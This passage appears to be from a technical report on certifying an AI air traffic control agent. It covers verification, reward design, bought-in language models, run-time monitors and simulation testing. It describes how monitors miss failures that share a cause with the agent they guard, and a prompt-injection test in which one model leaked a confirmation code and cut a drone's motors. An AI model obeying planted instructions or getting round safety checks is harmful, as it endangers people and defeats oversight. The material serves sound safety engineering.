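To test the climb network's stability, engineers could add a random altitude error of up to 25 feet to each test case and count how often the prediction changes by more than 100 feet per minute. Random errors rarely include the worst case, so an optimisation program can search within the same 25-foot limit for the error that changes the prediction most. EASA suggests adding the worst cases to the training data and retraining the model. The engineers then need new worst cases for the next test, because the old ones are now in the training data.

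*Development explainability* means giving engineers, certifiers and accident investigators enough technical detail to understand how a model reaches its results. EASA uses it as further evidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. For example, engineers might find that the climb network relies heavily on airline call signs because one airline in the training data flew mostly half-empty aircraft. Ordinary tests would miss this fault until that airline began flying fuller aircraft. Explanations are better at exposing such faults than at proving there are none, since an explanation of one prediction may not apply to the next.

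### Formal verification and the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody tested. Its best-known use on neural networks involves ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system designed to succeed TCAS. ACAS Xu is the version for drones.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a precomputed table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 gigabytes even after a 180-fold reduction, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in far less space.

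In 2017 a program called Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder within a certain range is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. Each network has 300 hidden ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If it is fixed which nodes pass on their input, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary, but its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

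*Abstract interpretation* is faster because it tracks ranges of values through the network, but it is less precise. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, simple range arithmetic gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Because of this imprecision, the method may fail to prove a true property of a real network. *Reachability analysis* follows the network's effect on the aircraft over time, which matters for an agent because a series of individually reasonable commands can still end in a conflict.

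Tools can now handle much larger networks if the property is narrow enough. The 2022 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties concerned small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. Galibert and colleagues likewise found that most verifiable properties are local, meaning that they hold only near a chosen input. This finding is somewhat more credible because one of the project's three partners, Numalis, sells a formal verification tool. Proofs of local properties fall far short of showing that the sector agent never sends a conflicting clearance. Christensen and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, no tool was both scalable and *complete*, meaning always able to settle whether a property holds.

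Reluplex's ten properties also leave most of the table unchecked, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice elsewhere. A *Safety Net* addresses this by comparing the network with the original table and storing every entry that the network gets wrong. In service, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds nothing. Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, with networks that reproduced at least 97% of the table. Each complete system matched its original table at every point, while the horizontal system shrank by almost three orders of magnitude and the vertical one by more than one.

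This guarantee covers only the points on a grid, so an input between two points falls outside the proof unless the system first rounds it to one of them. An earlier Safety Net covered whole regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The full ACAS X tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones. The main limit is that the network only compresses a table that already contains the right answers, and nobody has such a table for the sector agent.

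### Demonstrations at low assurance levels

Learned components can fit into existing development processes when their functions are less critical. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations up to DAL C, including a network that recognises runway signs, and conclude that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. EASA also initially caps criticality at DAL C, and Collins Aerospace is seeking FAA approval for its altitude network at DAL D.

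These demonstrations are encouraging, but DAL C is less demanding for a network than it may seem, because a single run satisfies its coverage rule. The data and the test results provide more informative evidence, but existing software standards contain little guidance on either. A research demonstration also doesn't have to pass a regulator's audit.

Critics of the W-shaped process object that applicants can meet some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and that others are impossible to verify, as Christensen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on engineering frameworks. An applicant should therefore agree early with the regulator on what will count as meeting each objective.

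### Reinforcement learning

The sector agent's main network learned from a reward in a simulator, without recorded correct answers. Like Issue 02, EASA's first rulemaking proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. But an applicant can work out much of the evidence it would need, because the reward replaces the labels and the simulator replaces the dataset.

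The reward needs the same scrutiny as a safety requirement. Suppose it deducts one point for each minute of delay and 1,000 points for each loss of separation. A shortcut that saves five minutes but has a 0.4% chance of causing a loss of separation gains five points and adds an average penalty of four, so a well-trained agent will take it. The developers have in effect decided, perhaps without noticing, that avoiding one loss of separation is worth 1,000 minutes of delay. Raising the penalty to a million points would reverse this choice, but might teach the agent to hold aircraft on the ground for hours. The applicant should document why it chose each weight and have safety engineers review the trade-offs.

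The simulator's accuracy also needs evidence. Suppose simulated aircraft always climb at 2,000 feet per minute, but a heavy real aircraft on a hot day climbs at only 1,200. Climbing 1,000 feet then takes 50 seconds instead of the simulated 30. At 480 knots, the aircraft flies another 2.7 nautical miles in the extra time, which is more than half the required separation. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it reinforces whatever scores well, so the agent may come to depend on a manoeuvre that works only in the simulator.

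In Project Bluebird, the Alan Turing Institute, the British air traffic service NATS and the University of Exeter built a simulation of the London Area Control Centre that incorporates data from over 20 million flights. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a reinforcement-learning agent they trained in this simulation. A close match between simulated and recorded flights is good evidence that the simulator is realistic for traffic under human control, but weaker evidence that it is realistic for situations that only the agent would create.

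The applicant needs to test the agent on scenarios it never met in training, preferably in a second simulator built by different people. The sample size, n, is the number of independent scenarios, however many clearances each one contains. Developers can run 36 million simulated scenarios far more easily than they can record 36 million flights, so sample size is no longer the main obstacle, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. The applicant should also train the agent several times from different random starts, because two agents with the same average score may handle a rare emergency differently.

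### Symbolic AI

Engineers can read the facts and rules that symbolic AI relies on. If the sector agent used symbolic AI to set priorities, one rule might be that aircraft in an emergency go first, and another that civil aircraft stay out of military airspace. The program that applies the rules can be developed as conventional software, and engineers can trace a bad decision back to the rules behind it.

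The remaining difficulty is showing that the rules are correct, complete and consistent. Rules that are sensible individually can conflict, as these two do when the shortest route for an aircraft in an emergency crosses military airspace. With 200 rules, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three to check. Software can find logical contradictions, but only experts can judge whether a rule is true or whether one is missing. According to mefby, EASA proposes a separate form of assurance for these systems in Issue 03. It would focus on the quality of the knowledge rather than the code, much as learning assurance focuses on the data.

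### Bought-in language models

The sector agent's language model is the hardest component to support with evidence. The applicant bought it from an AI company and can't inspect the training data. Issue 02 sets conditions for bought-in models in general, though EASA left language models themselves to later issues. The applicant would have to:

- assess whether the model's original purpose, operating conditions, performance and documentation suit the new use;
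- build its own test set, to the same data quality requirements as for any other model;
- test the model's accuracy, stability and robustness on that set;
- control which version it uses;
- rely on the supplier's documents for the training objectives, and meet those objectives itself if the documents fall short.

The last condition is close to impossible to meet with a typical commercial language model. An applicant who buys a model that someone else trained can't produce its training curves or show that data the applicant has never seen were representative. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may also change it without the applicant's knowledge, so a contract would have to guarantee a fixed version.

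Issue 03 appears to be more accommodating. Besides the strict criticality limits, the only condition that mefby mentions is careful performance evaluation.

Supporters of this approach can point out that aviation already accepts some things based on their performance. Control centres use commercial software not written for aviation, and examiners license pilots by testing how well they perform. If the language model only has to sort messages into "request", "reply" and "refer to the controller", the applicant can label 100,000 real messages and measure its error rate to within half a percentage point. Combined with the criticality limit, that evidence might be enough. Requiring applicants to supply the training data would exclude nearly every capable model, including some that might catch messages a busy controller would miss.

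But passing a test is weaker evidence for a language model than for a pilot. Examiners know from long experience how people fail, and that a change of punctuation won't confuse a pilot who passes, but they don't know this about a new language model. A buyer who can't see the training data also can't show that the test questions weren't in it.

*Pre-Flight* (2026), a test of aviation knowledge, illustrates both this problem and the limits of current models. It has 300 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as airport ground operations and international regulations. The best model scored 82.7%, up from roughly 75% in early 2025, while an informal quiz of aviation professionals suggested that experts would score about 95%. Even if the questions were a random sample of real work, a model's score on 300 of them could differ from its true score by almost eight percentage points. The questions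 are also public, so future models may train on them. *Pre-Flight* presents this kind of test as a precondition for uses that are not safety-critical, which is a much lower bar than reading messages from pilots would require.

Similar gaps affect language models that help engineers with safety work. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes tools that generate hazard scenarios from incident reports. Formal acceptance would still require trials on real certification programmes, monitoring for invented facts, and an ODD for the language model that covers its training data. A company that rents the model can't write that ODD without the supplier's help.

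The case for allowing bought-in models is strongest where the task is narrow, the answers are easy to check and a mistake does little harm. An applicant can then partly solve the independence problem by testing only on messages recorded after the supplier finished training the model, since those can't have been in the training data. The sector agent's message sorter might qualify if unclear messages go to the controller. A language model that chooses clearances would not qualify, because a wrong choice could put two aircraft in conflict and no set of labelled messages covers the situations it would face.

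## Containing the agent with verified safeguards

A component that makes mistakes can still be part of a safe system if something reliable stops those mistakes from doing harm. In *run-time assurance*, a simple verified monitor watches an unverified component and hands control to a verified backup when the system is about to cross a limit.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a well-documented example of a safeguard against pilot failure. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to show that the safeguard doesn't depend on how the main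 controller works. Auto GCAS would have responded the same way if a faulty neural network had been flying the aircraft.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea goes back to the *Simplex architecture*, a term from 1998. Simplex combines a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simpler verified controller, a monitor and a switch. The standards body ASTM turned this into a drone standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The table applies its parts to the sector agent.

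| Part in F3269 | What it does | In the sector agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex function | Does the main work without full assurance | Neural network and language model |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other safeguards use them | Compares radar tracks with the positions that aircraft broadcast |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects a backup | Checks whether the backup would still work after each clearance |
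| Switch | Passes on commands from the function in control | Gate in front of the datalink |
| Recovery function | Keeps the operation safe | Conventional software that separates aircraft by altitude |

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the revision, explain the thinking behind it in *ASTM F3269*. The safeguards must meet the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. They must also *cover* the complex function, meaning that in every condition where it operates, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can keep the system safe. The applicant must close any gap with a new safeguard or forbid operation there. If the sector agent's backup can handle only ten aircraft, the agent may control only ten, even if its network performs well with 14.

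ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written with drones in mind, but according to its scope note it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. The FAA's automation framework does not mention run-time assurance, the method F3269 covers. An applicant who wants to use F3269 for air traffic control should therefore get the regulator's agreement before building anything.

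### When to hand over

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *allowed* states, which break no limit now, from *safe* states, from which the backup can keep the system within its limits from now on. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not in a safe state because braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor has to hand control to the backup before the system leaves the safe states.

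Take again two aircraft flying head-on at the same level and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute. The backup tells one of them to climb 1,000 feet, which its crew must complete before the aircraft are within 5 miles of each other. The crew take 30 seconds to receive the message and start climbing, and a heavy aircraft climbing at 1,200 feet per minute needs another 50. The monitor checks the situation at each radar update, every 8 seconds. It must hand over at this distance:

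5 miles + closing speed × (reaction time + climb time + time between checks)

The times add up to 88 seconds, during which the aircraft get 23.5 miles closer, so the monitor has to act when they are about 28.5 miles apart. At 20 miles, the aircraft are still four times as far apart as the rules require, but this backup can no longer keep them separated.

The monitor switches too late if its designers assume too fast a climb rate. If they assumed 2,000 feet per minute, it would not switch until the horizontal distance was 23.1 miles. In the worst case, the heavy aircraft would have climbed only 600 feet by the time that distance fell to 5 miles. The monitor should therefore use the slowest credible climb rate. It should not use the climb network's prediction, because it would then depend on a component it is supposed to guard against.

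Real traffic is too complicated for one formula, so a monitor can instead check each command by simulation. It predicts the situation just after the command, then simulates the backup from there. It accepts the command only if, in the simulation, the aircraft stay separated and end in a state they can maintain. Otherwise it starts the backup at once, which still works because the monitor confirmed that it would in the previous check. The drawback is that predictions get less accurate further into the future.

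The designers also need a rule for handing control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the agent may propose the same bad clearance again, and the crew would receive alternating instructions. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. For the sector agent, requiring a reset by a controller might be better.

Some designs replace the switch with a filter, which changes an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one such method, control barrier functions, to an F-16. A filter intervenes more smoothly than a switch, but it needs either a mathematical description of the safe states or more computation at run time.

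### Detecting that the agent has left its domain

The backup must also take over when conditions leave the operational design domain (ODD), because the evidence for the network no longer applies there. Ordinary code can check for this by counting aircraft and reading the time stamps on radar data. Here too, the handover has to begin early. If the ODD allows at most 14 aircraft, a fifteenth will arrive in four minutes, and a controller needs three minutes to take over, the system must start the handover within one minute.

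Unfamiliar combinations of conditions are harder to detect. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, point out that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are also learned, so they need the same hard-to-produce evidence as the network. The network's own uncertainty estimates are not a reliable substitute for a separate detector. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, notes that these estimates get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check is most needed.

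A network can also fail on an input well inside its domain, and a domain monitor won't detect the failure. The sector agent therefore also needs a check on its outputs. A conflict checker can reject a bad clearance whether or not the traffic is unusual.

### Safety Nets and the hybrid ACAS Xu

Engineers can find every error in advance if they have a complete table of right answers. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets, published in August 2026, use such a table to list their known errors. The researchers built a horizontal system of 40 small networks to advise turns and a vertical system of nine to advise climbs and descents. They trained and tested the networks on the same complete tables because the aim was to memorise known answers, not to generalise beyond them.

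| | Horizontal | Vertical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table entries checked | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the error list | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit on a recent flight management computer, and collision avoidance needs only about one answer a second. A worse network would make the system larger but no less correct, because the list would grow to cover the extra errors. In the vertical system, the list already takes up more than 99% of the space.

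Rounding real situations to the nearest grid point weakens the guarantee. The horizontal table has 41 bearings around the circle. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 50,000 feet, that moves the intruder almost 4,000 feet sideways. Advice that is right for the rounded position may therefore be wrong for the real one. The horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots.

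*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced this hybrid of networks and a conventional lookup in 2021, and it did cover the space between grid points. As Christensen and colleagues describe the method, its developers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes. They used a fast verification tool to try to prove that all the advice the network could give within a box agreed with the table, then ran slower tools on the boxes still undecided. Any box without a proof went on the list, and in service the system uses the table's answer there. The networks took up at least 122 megabytes and the list no more than 162 kilobytes. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later used ACAS Xu to work out how an applicant could argue compliance with the coming industry standard.

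### Checking a language model's commands

The sector agent has no table of right answers, so its safeguards have to check each command as it arrives. This is very hard if a language model can send free text to an aircraft, but much easier if the model can only call tools with typed fields, such as a flight number and an altitude, which ordinary code can check.

In Ramos Silva and Burke's drone system, the model can use 98 tools, and conventional software checks every call before it reaches the autopilot. The software checks who sent the command, what state the drone is in, how dangerous the command is, and how often the model has repeated it. It then enforces altitude and speed limits and a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross. If the checks themselves fail, the software blocks the command. If the drone's position data are out of date, it refuses commands that start a movement but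 still lets the drone land.

The software's checks typically add 0.12 milliseconds. The models typically took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds to respond, and their response time has no upper limit, so anything with a deadline has to run outside the model. Each refusal includes the broken rule and a suggested remedy. This seems to work, since models completed 22 of the 27 routine missions in which the software had refused a command.

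To test the geofence, the researchers told models to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres away. The model declined in 48 of 110 trials and the software blocked the flight in the other 62, so no drone left the permitted zone. With a similar server that had no geofence, drones left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

The 62 trials produced no failures, but this supports only a failure rate below about 5%, and all the trials used the same order. Better evidence could come from the code, because a geofence is simple geometry that engineers can test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct. The researchers have not yet proved theirs correct, and they found defects in their own safety software, including an altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence. Their geofence also ignores altitude, and a command from another program connected to the drone would bypass the server.

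One safeguard, which required a one-time code to confirm dangerous commands such as cutting the motors, failed because the software sent the code to the model. The researchers planted an instruction in the model's input to cut the motors. One model, Grok 4.20 with reasoning turned off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, though the simulated drone was on the ground each time. Confirmation has to use a channel that the model can neither read nor write. In the sector agent, for example, the controller should approve an unusual clearance with a button that the agent cannot operate.

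A similar gate for the sector agent would enforce the limits already set on its clearances. It would also refuse a clearance if the radar data were more than 8 seconds old, conditions were outside the ODD, or the backup would no longer work afterwards.

A safeguard that only refuses commands is not enough, because two converging aircraft will keep converging if they receive no new command. F3269 therefore requires a recovery function. The drone system mostly lacks one, though a drone that receives no new command can usually hover.

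### Faults that blind the monitor too

Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe clearance once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe clearance in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe clearance gets through once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the unsafe proposals come from faults that also prevent the monitor from detecting them, such as the radar error in the earlier fault tree, the rate rises to about once in 100,000 hours.

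Unsafe proposals get past the monitor at a rate of u × (c + (1 − c) × m), where u is the rate of unsafe proposals, c is the share caused by faults common to the agent and the monitor, and m is the share of the rest that the monitor misses independently. The table shows that a better monitor helps little once the two have faults in common.

| Unsafe proposals from common faults | Hours per undetected unsafe clearance, if the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 | The same, if it misses 1 in a million |
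| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 5 million | 9.9 million |
| 0.1% | 910,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At 1%, making the monitor a hundred times better gains almost nothing, and the applicant should spend the money on independence.

One approach is to give the monitor its own sensors. Fenn and colleagues describe such a design, along with a published objection that the main system will usually have better sensors. That matters less if the monitor has an easier job, and the sector agent's monitor only has to check whether aircraft are far enough apart. If its position for each aircraft may be off by a mile, it can add two miles to the handover distance.

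Software can also be a common cause of failure. *GURU* reports that the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants with digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the usual defence is to use different designs. Different designs can still be based on the same misunderstanding, so separate teams should also review the requirements.

The share of unsafe proposals caused by common faults is very hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.01%, an applicant would need about 30,000 independent unsafe proposals, none of them caused by a common fault. If the agent makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of simulation. Deliberately freezing the radar feed or corrupting the wind data is much quicker, but it covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

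### False alarms

A monitor that is too cautious also causes trouble. Suppose the sector agent sends 120 clearances an hour, including one dangerous clearance every 1,000 hours, and the monitor wrongly stops one good clearance in 1,000. Over 1,000 hours, controllers will see about 120 false alarms and one real one, and they will soon learn that an alarm almost never means danger.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain to start a successful recovery. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

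The sector agent can't wait that long, because its backup needs 80 seconds. Many apparent conflicts resolve themselves in that time, for example when an aircraft levels off as planned, so an early alarm is more likely to be false. Waiting longer would reduce false alarms but make more handovers too late. A faster backup helps with both. If crews responded in 10 seconds instead of 30, the handover distance would fall from 28.5 miles to 23.1.

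### Tasks with no safe stop

A safeguard can stop a car or make a fixed-wing drone circle, but if it stops the sector agent, the aircraft the agent controls keep flying at eight miles a minute, some of them towards each other.

The best reply is to keep a fallback plan ready at all times. The monitor could reject any clearance unless it has checked a plan that keeps every aircraft in the sector separated for the next ten minutes. If the agent fails, the aircraft follow the latest checked plan. Hobbs and colleagues point out that unverified software may propose these plans, as long as a verified monitor checks them. If the software finds no new plan, the previous one is still good.

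But a ten-minute plan works only if somebody can take over within ten minutes and neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic. A storm or an emergency descent could also ruin the plan before the ten minutes are up. F3269 allows a person to act as the recovery function, but the applicant would have to show that a controller can take over a busy sector in time.

An agent could save fuel and time even if the conventional software that backs it up can always find a safe plan. The backup's plans can be inefficient because it might hold aircraft at low altitudes or send them on long detours, which is acceptable for ten minutes but expensive all day. However, the agent could not safely handle more traffic than the backup can, so an air traffic service that wants an agent to fit more aircraft into a sector would first need a better backup.

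*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) concerns agents that change long-lived engineering records, for which there may be no single safe controller to switch to. For example, stopping a maintenance agent halfway could leave a hangar booking cancelled and the replacement not yet made, and restoring the old plan on the computer would not bring back the hangar space.

### Whether containment lowers the agent's assurance level

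Companies like run-time assurance partly because it might let them build the agent itself to a lower assurance level. There is a precedent in conventional software. If the monitor and backup meet DAL A, current practice can allow DAL C for the complex function that they protect. Fenn and colleagues set out what the same reduction would require for a neural network:

- The network must still meet DAL C, and the applicant can take credit for the reduction only once. If the aircraft's design has already lowered the function's level because another system backs it up, the monitor earns no further reduction.
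- The monitor must detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think that isolating the monitor could satisfy the last condition, but they doubt that the others are achievable.

F3269 is more permissive. ASTM intends it for functions that may lack the usual development evidence, including commercial products whose source code is unavailable. Hobbs and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, but that some confidence must already exist. A simple calculation supports their position. If a poorly built agent made an unsafe proposal every hour, a fully independent monitor that missed one in 10,000 would let one through every 10,000 hours. With a better agent that made one every 1,000 hours, the same monitor would let one through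 every 10 million hours. The poorly built agent would also require the backup to step in every hour.

Even EASA's proposed Issue 03 would allow a reduction of only one level. Ramos Silva and Burke report that it would allow a large general-purpose language model only up to DAL D, and only if the model contributes to no more than a slight loss of safety. A DAL A monitor would not make such a model acceptable in a DAL A function, because the model would still fall short of DAL C.

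The claim is strongest where a simple rule covers every dangerous output and a safe response is always available, as with a drone inside a geofence. It is weak for the sector agent because the applicant would save some work on the network but would have to build a conflict monitor and a backup for the whole sector, both to the level the agent could not reach.

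## Testing the whole agent in simulation and against human standards

An applicant who has evidence for the network, the language model and the safeguards still has to show that they work together. Testers check this by putting the complete agent in charge of simulated traffic. They use long runs to measure how often it fails, and expert examiners can judge from much shorter runs whether its technique is sound.

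### What failure-free hours can prove

If an agent fails at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−rn). That chance drops to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n failure-free hours a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one failure per billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. If the agent fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test would have to run for about 4.7 billion hours.

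Simulation can run these hours faster than real time. The British research partnership Project Bluebird runs its tests in a *digital twin*, a simulation built from the data of the real system it copies. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026), the twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed. Three billion hours would still take one machine about 6,800 years, or 1,000 machines about seven years. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the large-aircraft figure for a major failure condition, is far more practical because it needs 300,000 hours, which 100 machines could simulate in two and a half days.

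In the supervised sector agent, the language model and the controller would both slow the simulation down. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports typical response times of 0.26 to 1.74 seconds, depending on the model. At 50 times real speed, an hour of traffic takes 72 seconds to simulate. If the agent consults the slowest of those models 60 times in that hour, the waiting adds 104 seconds and the simulation slows to about 20 times real speed. The controller can't work faster than real time. Supervising 300,000 hours of traffic would take one person about 170 working years, so the applicant has to use a much smaller sample to estimate how many bad clearances controllers catch.

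The 3/n rule also requires that the simulated traffic match the traffic in service and that the testers notice every failure. The agent must stay the same too, because hours run on an old version don't count towards a new one.

### Searching for failures and rare-event simulation

Most simulated hours are uneventful, so testers can use a program to search for failures. The program varies the wind, climb rates, pilots' response times and starting positions. It keeps the changes that bring aircraft closer together and repeats the process until they lose separation. A few thousand runs may reveal a failure that random traffic would produce once in several million.

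Developers can then fix the fault, but they can't tell from the search how often it would have occurred. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, since it covers only the conditions the testers let it vary.

Language models can write test scenarios to specification, but someone has to check the results, because testers may misjudge an agent if a supposedly conflict-free scenario contains a conflict. *AirTrafficGen* (2025) includes a benchmark that asks models for traffic in which no two aircraft interact. At every scenario length tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged at most 0.1 interacting pairs, compared with 1.2 to 1.8 for a random baseline. Some smaller models did little better than random.

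Rare-event simulation can estimate a failure rate. One method, *importance sampling*, makes rare conditions common in the simulator, then corrects the estimate for how rare they really are. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 climbs unusually slowly, one crew in 1,000 takes more than a minute to respond, and the sector agent loses separation only when both happen in the same encounter. If the two conditions are independent, they coincide in one encounter in a million.

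The tester sets the simulator to produce each condition one time in ten, so both occur in one encounter in 100. In 10,000 simulated encounters, about 100 have both, and the agent loses separation in, say, 20 of them. Each of these counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, because the simulator made the combination 10,000 times too common. The estimated failure rate is 20 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or two failures in ten million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about five million encounters to produce one failure.

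The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities the tester puts in. If crews of heavy, slow-climbing aircraft also tend to respond late, the two conditions might coincide in one encounter in 50,000, and the true failure rate would be 20 times the estimate. The simulation can't reveal this error, because the tester set it up to treat the two conditions as independent.

Another method, *splitting*, divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose one encounter in 100 brings two aircraft within 10 miles of each other with no clearance issued to separate them. The simulator saves those moments and runs many continuations from each. If one continuation in 100 brings the aircraft within 7 miles, and one in 100 from there leads to a loss of separation, the overall rate is one in a million. The tester needs only a few thousand runs per stage to estimate it. Splitting suits failures that develop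 gradually. It helps less with a language model that misreads an altitude, because that failure happens in a single step.

### How Project Bluebird examines agents

Human controllers qualify without billions of hours of testing, and Project Bluebird has adapted part of their training for machines. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes the result, Machine Basic Training. It is based on the five-month course that the air traffic service NATS gives all new trainee controllers. Trainees study in a classroom and work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and they must pass the course before starting advanced training.

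The course implements UK regulations on controller training. NATS maps the legal requirements to specific lessons and exams. A practical exam can measure 39 of the resulting objectives, such as identifying separation problems and appreciating the relative speeds of aircraft. The researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what an agent should have to do.

NATS grades trainees on six competencies, of which the machine version covers four:

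- **Safety** means maintaining the required separation by a method that doesn't rely on later corrections.
- **Controlling** means using headings, climbs and descents effectively.
- **Planning** means foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them.
- **Coordination** means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level and place.

The researchers left out communication and human factors, such as how trainees cope with their own mistakes. The agents send commands through software, so they don't have to speak clearly or notice when a pilot reads back an instruction incorrectly.

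Developers can use the practice exercises freely but cannot see the exam exercises. In the exam, an agent controls traffic in three 30-minute runs while an instructor watches. For each run, the instructor grades every competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and explains the grades in a written report. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may forgive an isolated slip but not a pattern of errors, and the agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

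Because the grades depend on judgement, the researchers tested whether instructors agree. They replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each run independently. The average Spearman correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two people rank the runs identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64, compared with an average of about 0.14 if seven instructors graded at random.

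These two figures are almost the same evidence, because with seven raters the average correlation equals (7W − 1)/6, so a W of 0.64 gives 0.58. Agreement was well above chance, but the same run could still get different grades from different instructors. An applicant could reduce this variation by having several instructors grade each run. Instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees, so unfamiliar machine behaviour did not seem to confuse them.

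### Results for Hawk and Falcon

Two agents have taken the exam, and neither contains a learned component. Hawk follows a decision tree based on expert interviews and training materials. Falcon is an optimiser that adjusts each aircraft's planned waypoints and levels until it finds an efficient set of paths that meets the safety requirements.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
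| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The written reports helped the developers improve Hawk. In January the assessor noted that three aircraft missed their exit levels, one of them by enough to involve two other sectors. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans were short-term and not always fully developed. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at its agreed level.

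This progress is real, but the results may slightly overstate it. If the August exam reused January's exercises, the developers had already read detailed reports on them, so the exam was no longer fully hidden.

### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Both agents failed on safety because they did not always ensure that aircraft would stay apart, even though the assessors recorded no loss of separation. Separation is ensured if it will hold even when the controller gives no further instructions, the wind changes or a pilot responds late.

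Suppose one aircraft is at 33,000 feet and needs to climb to 37,000. Another is crossing its path at 36,000 feet, and the two will be within 5 miles in two and a half minutes. An agent that expects a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute can clear the first aircraft straight to 37,000. The climb would take two minutes, leaving 30 seconds to spare. But if the aircraft climbs at only 1,200 feet per minute, it will be at exactly 36,000 feet when the two come within 5 miles. Trainee controllers learn to clear it to 35,000 feet first, then to 37,000 once the other aircraft has passed. This is safe at any climb rate, even if the radio fails.

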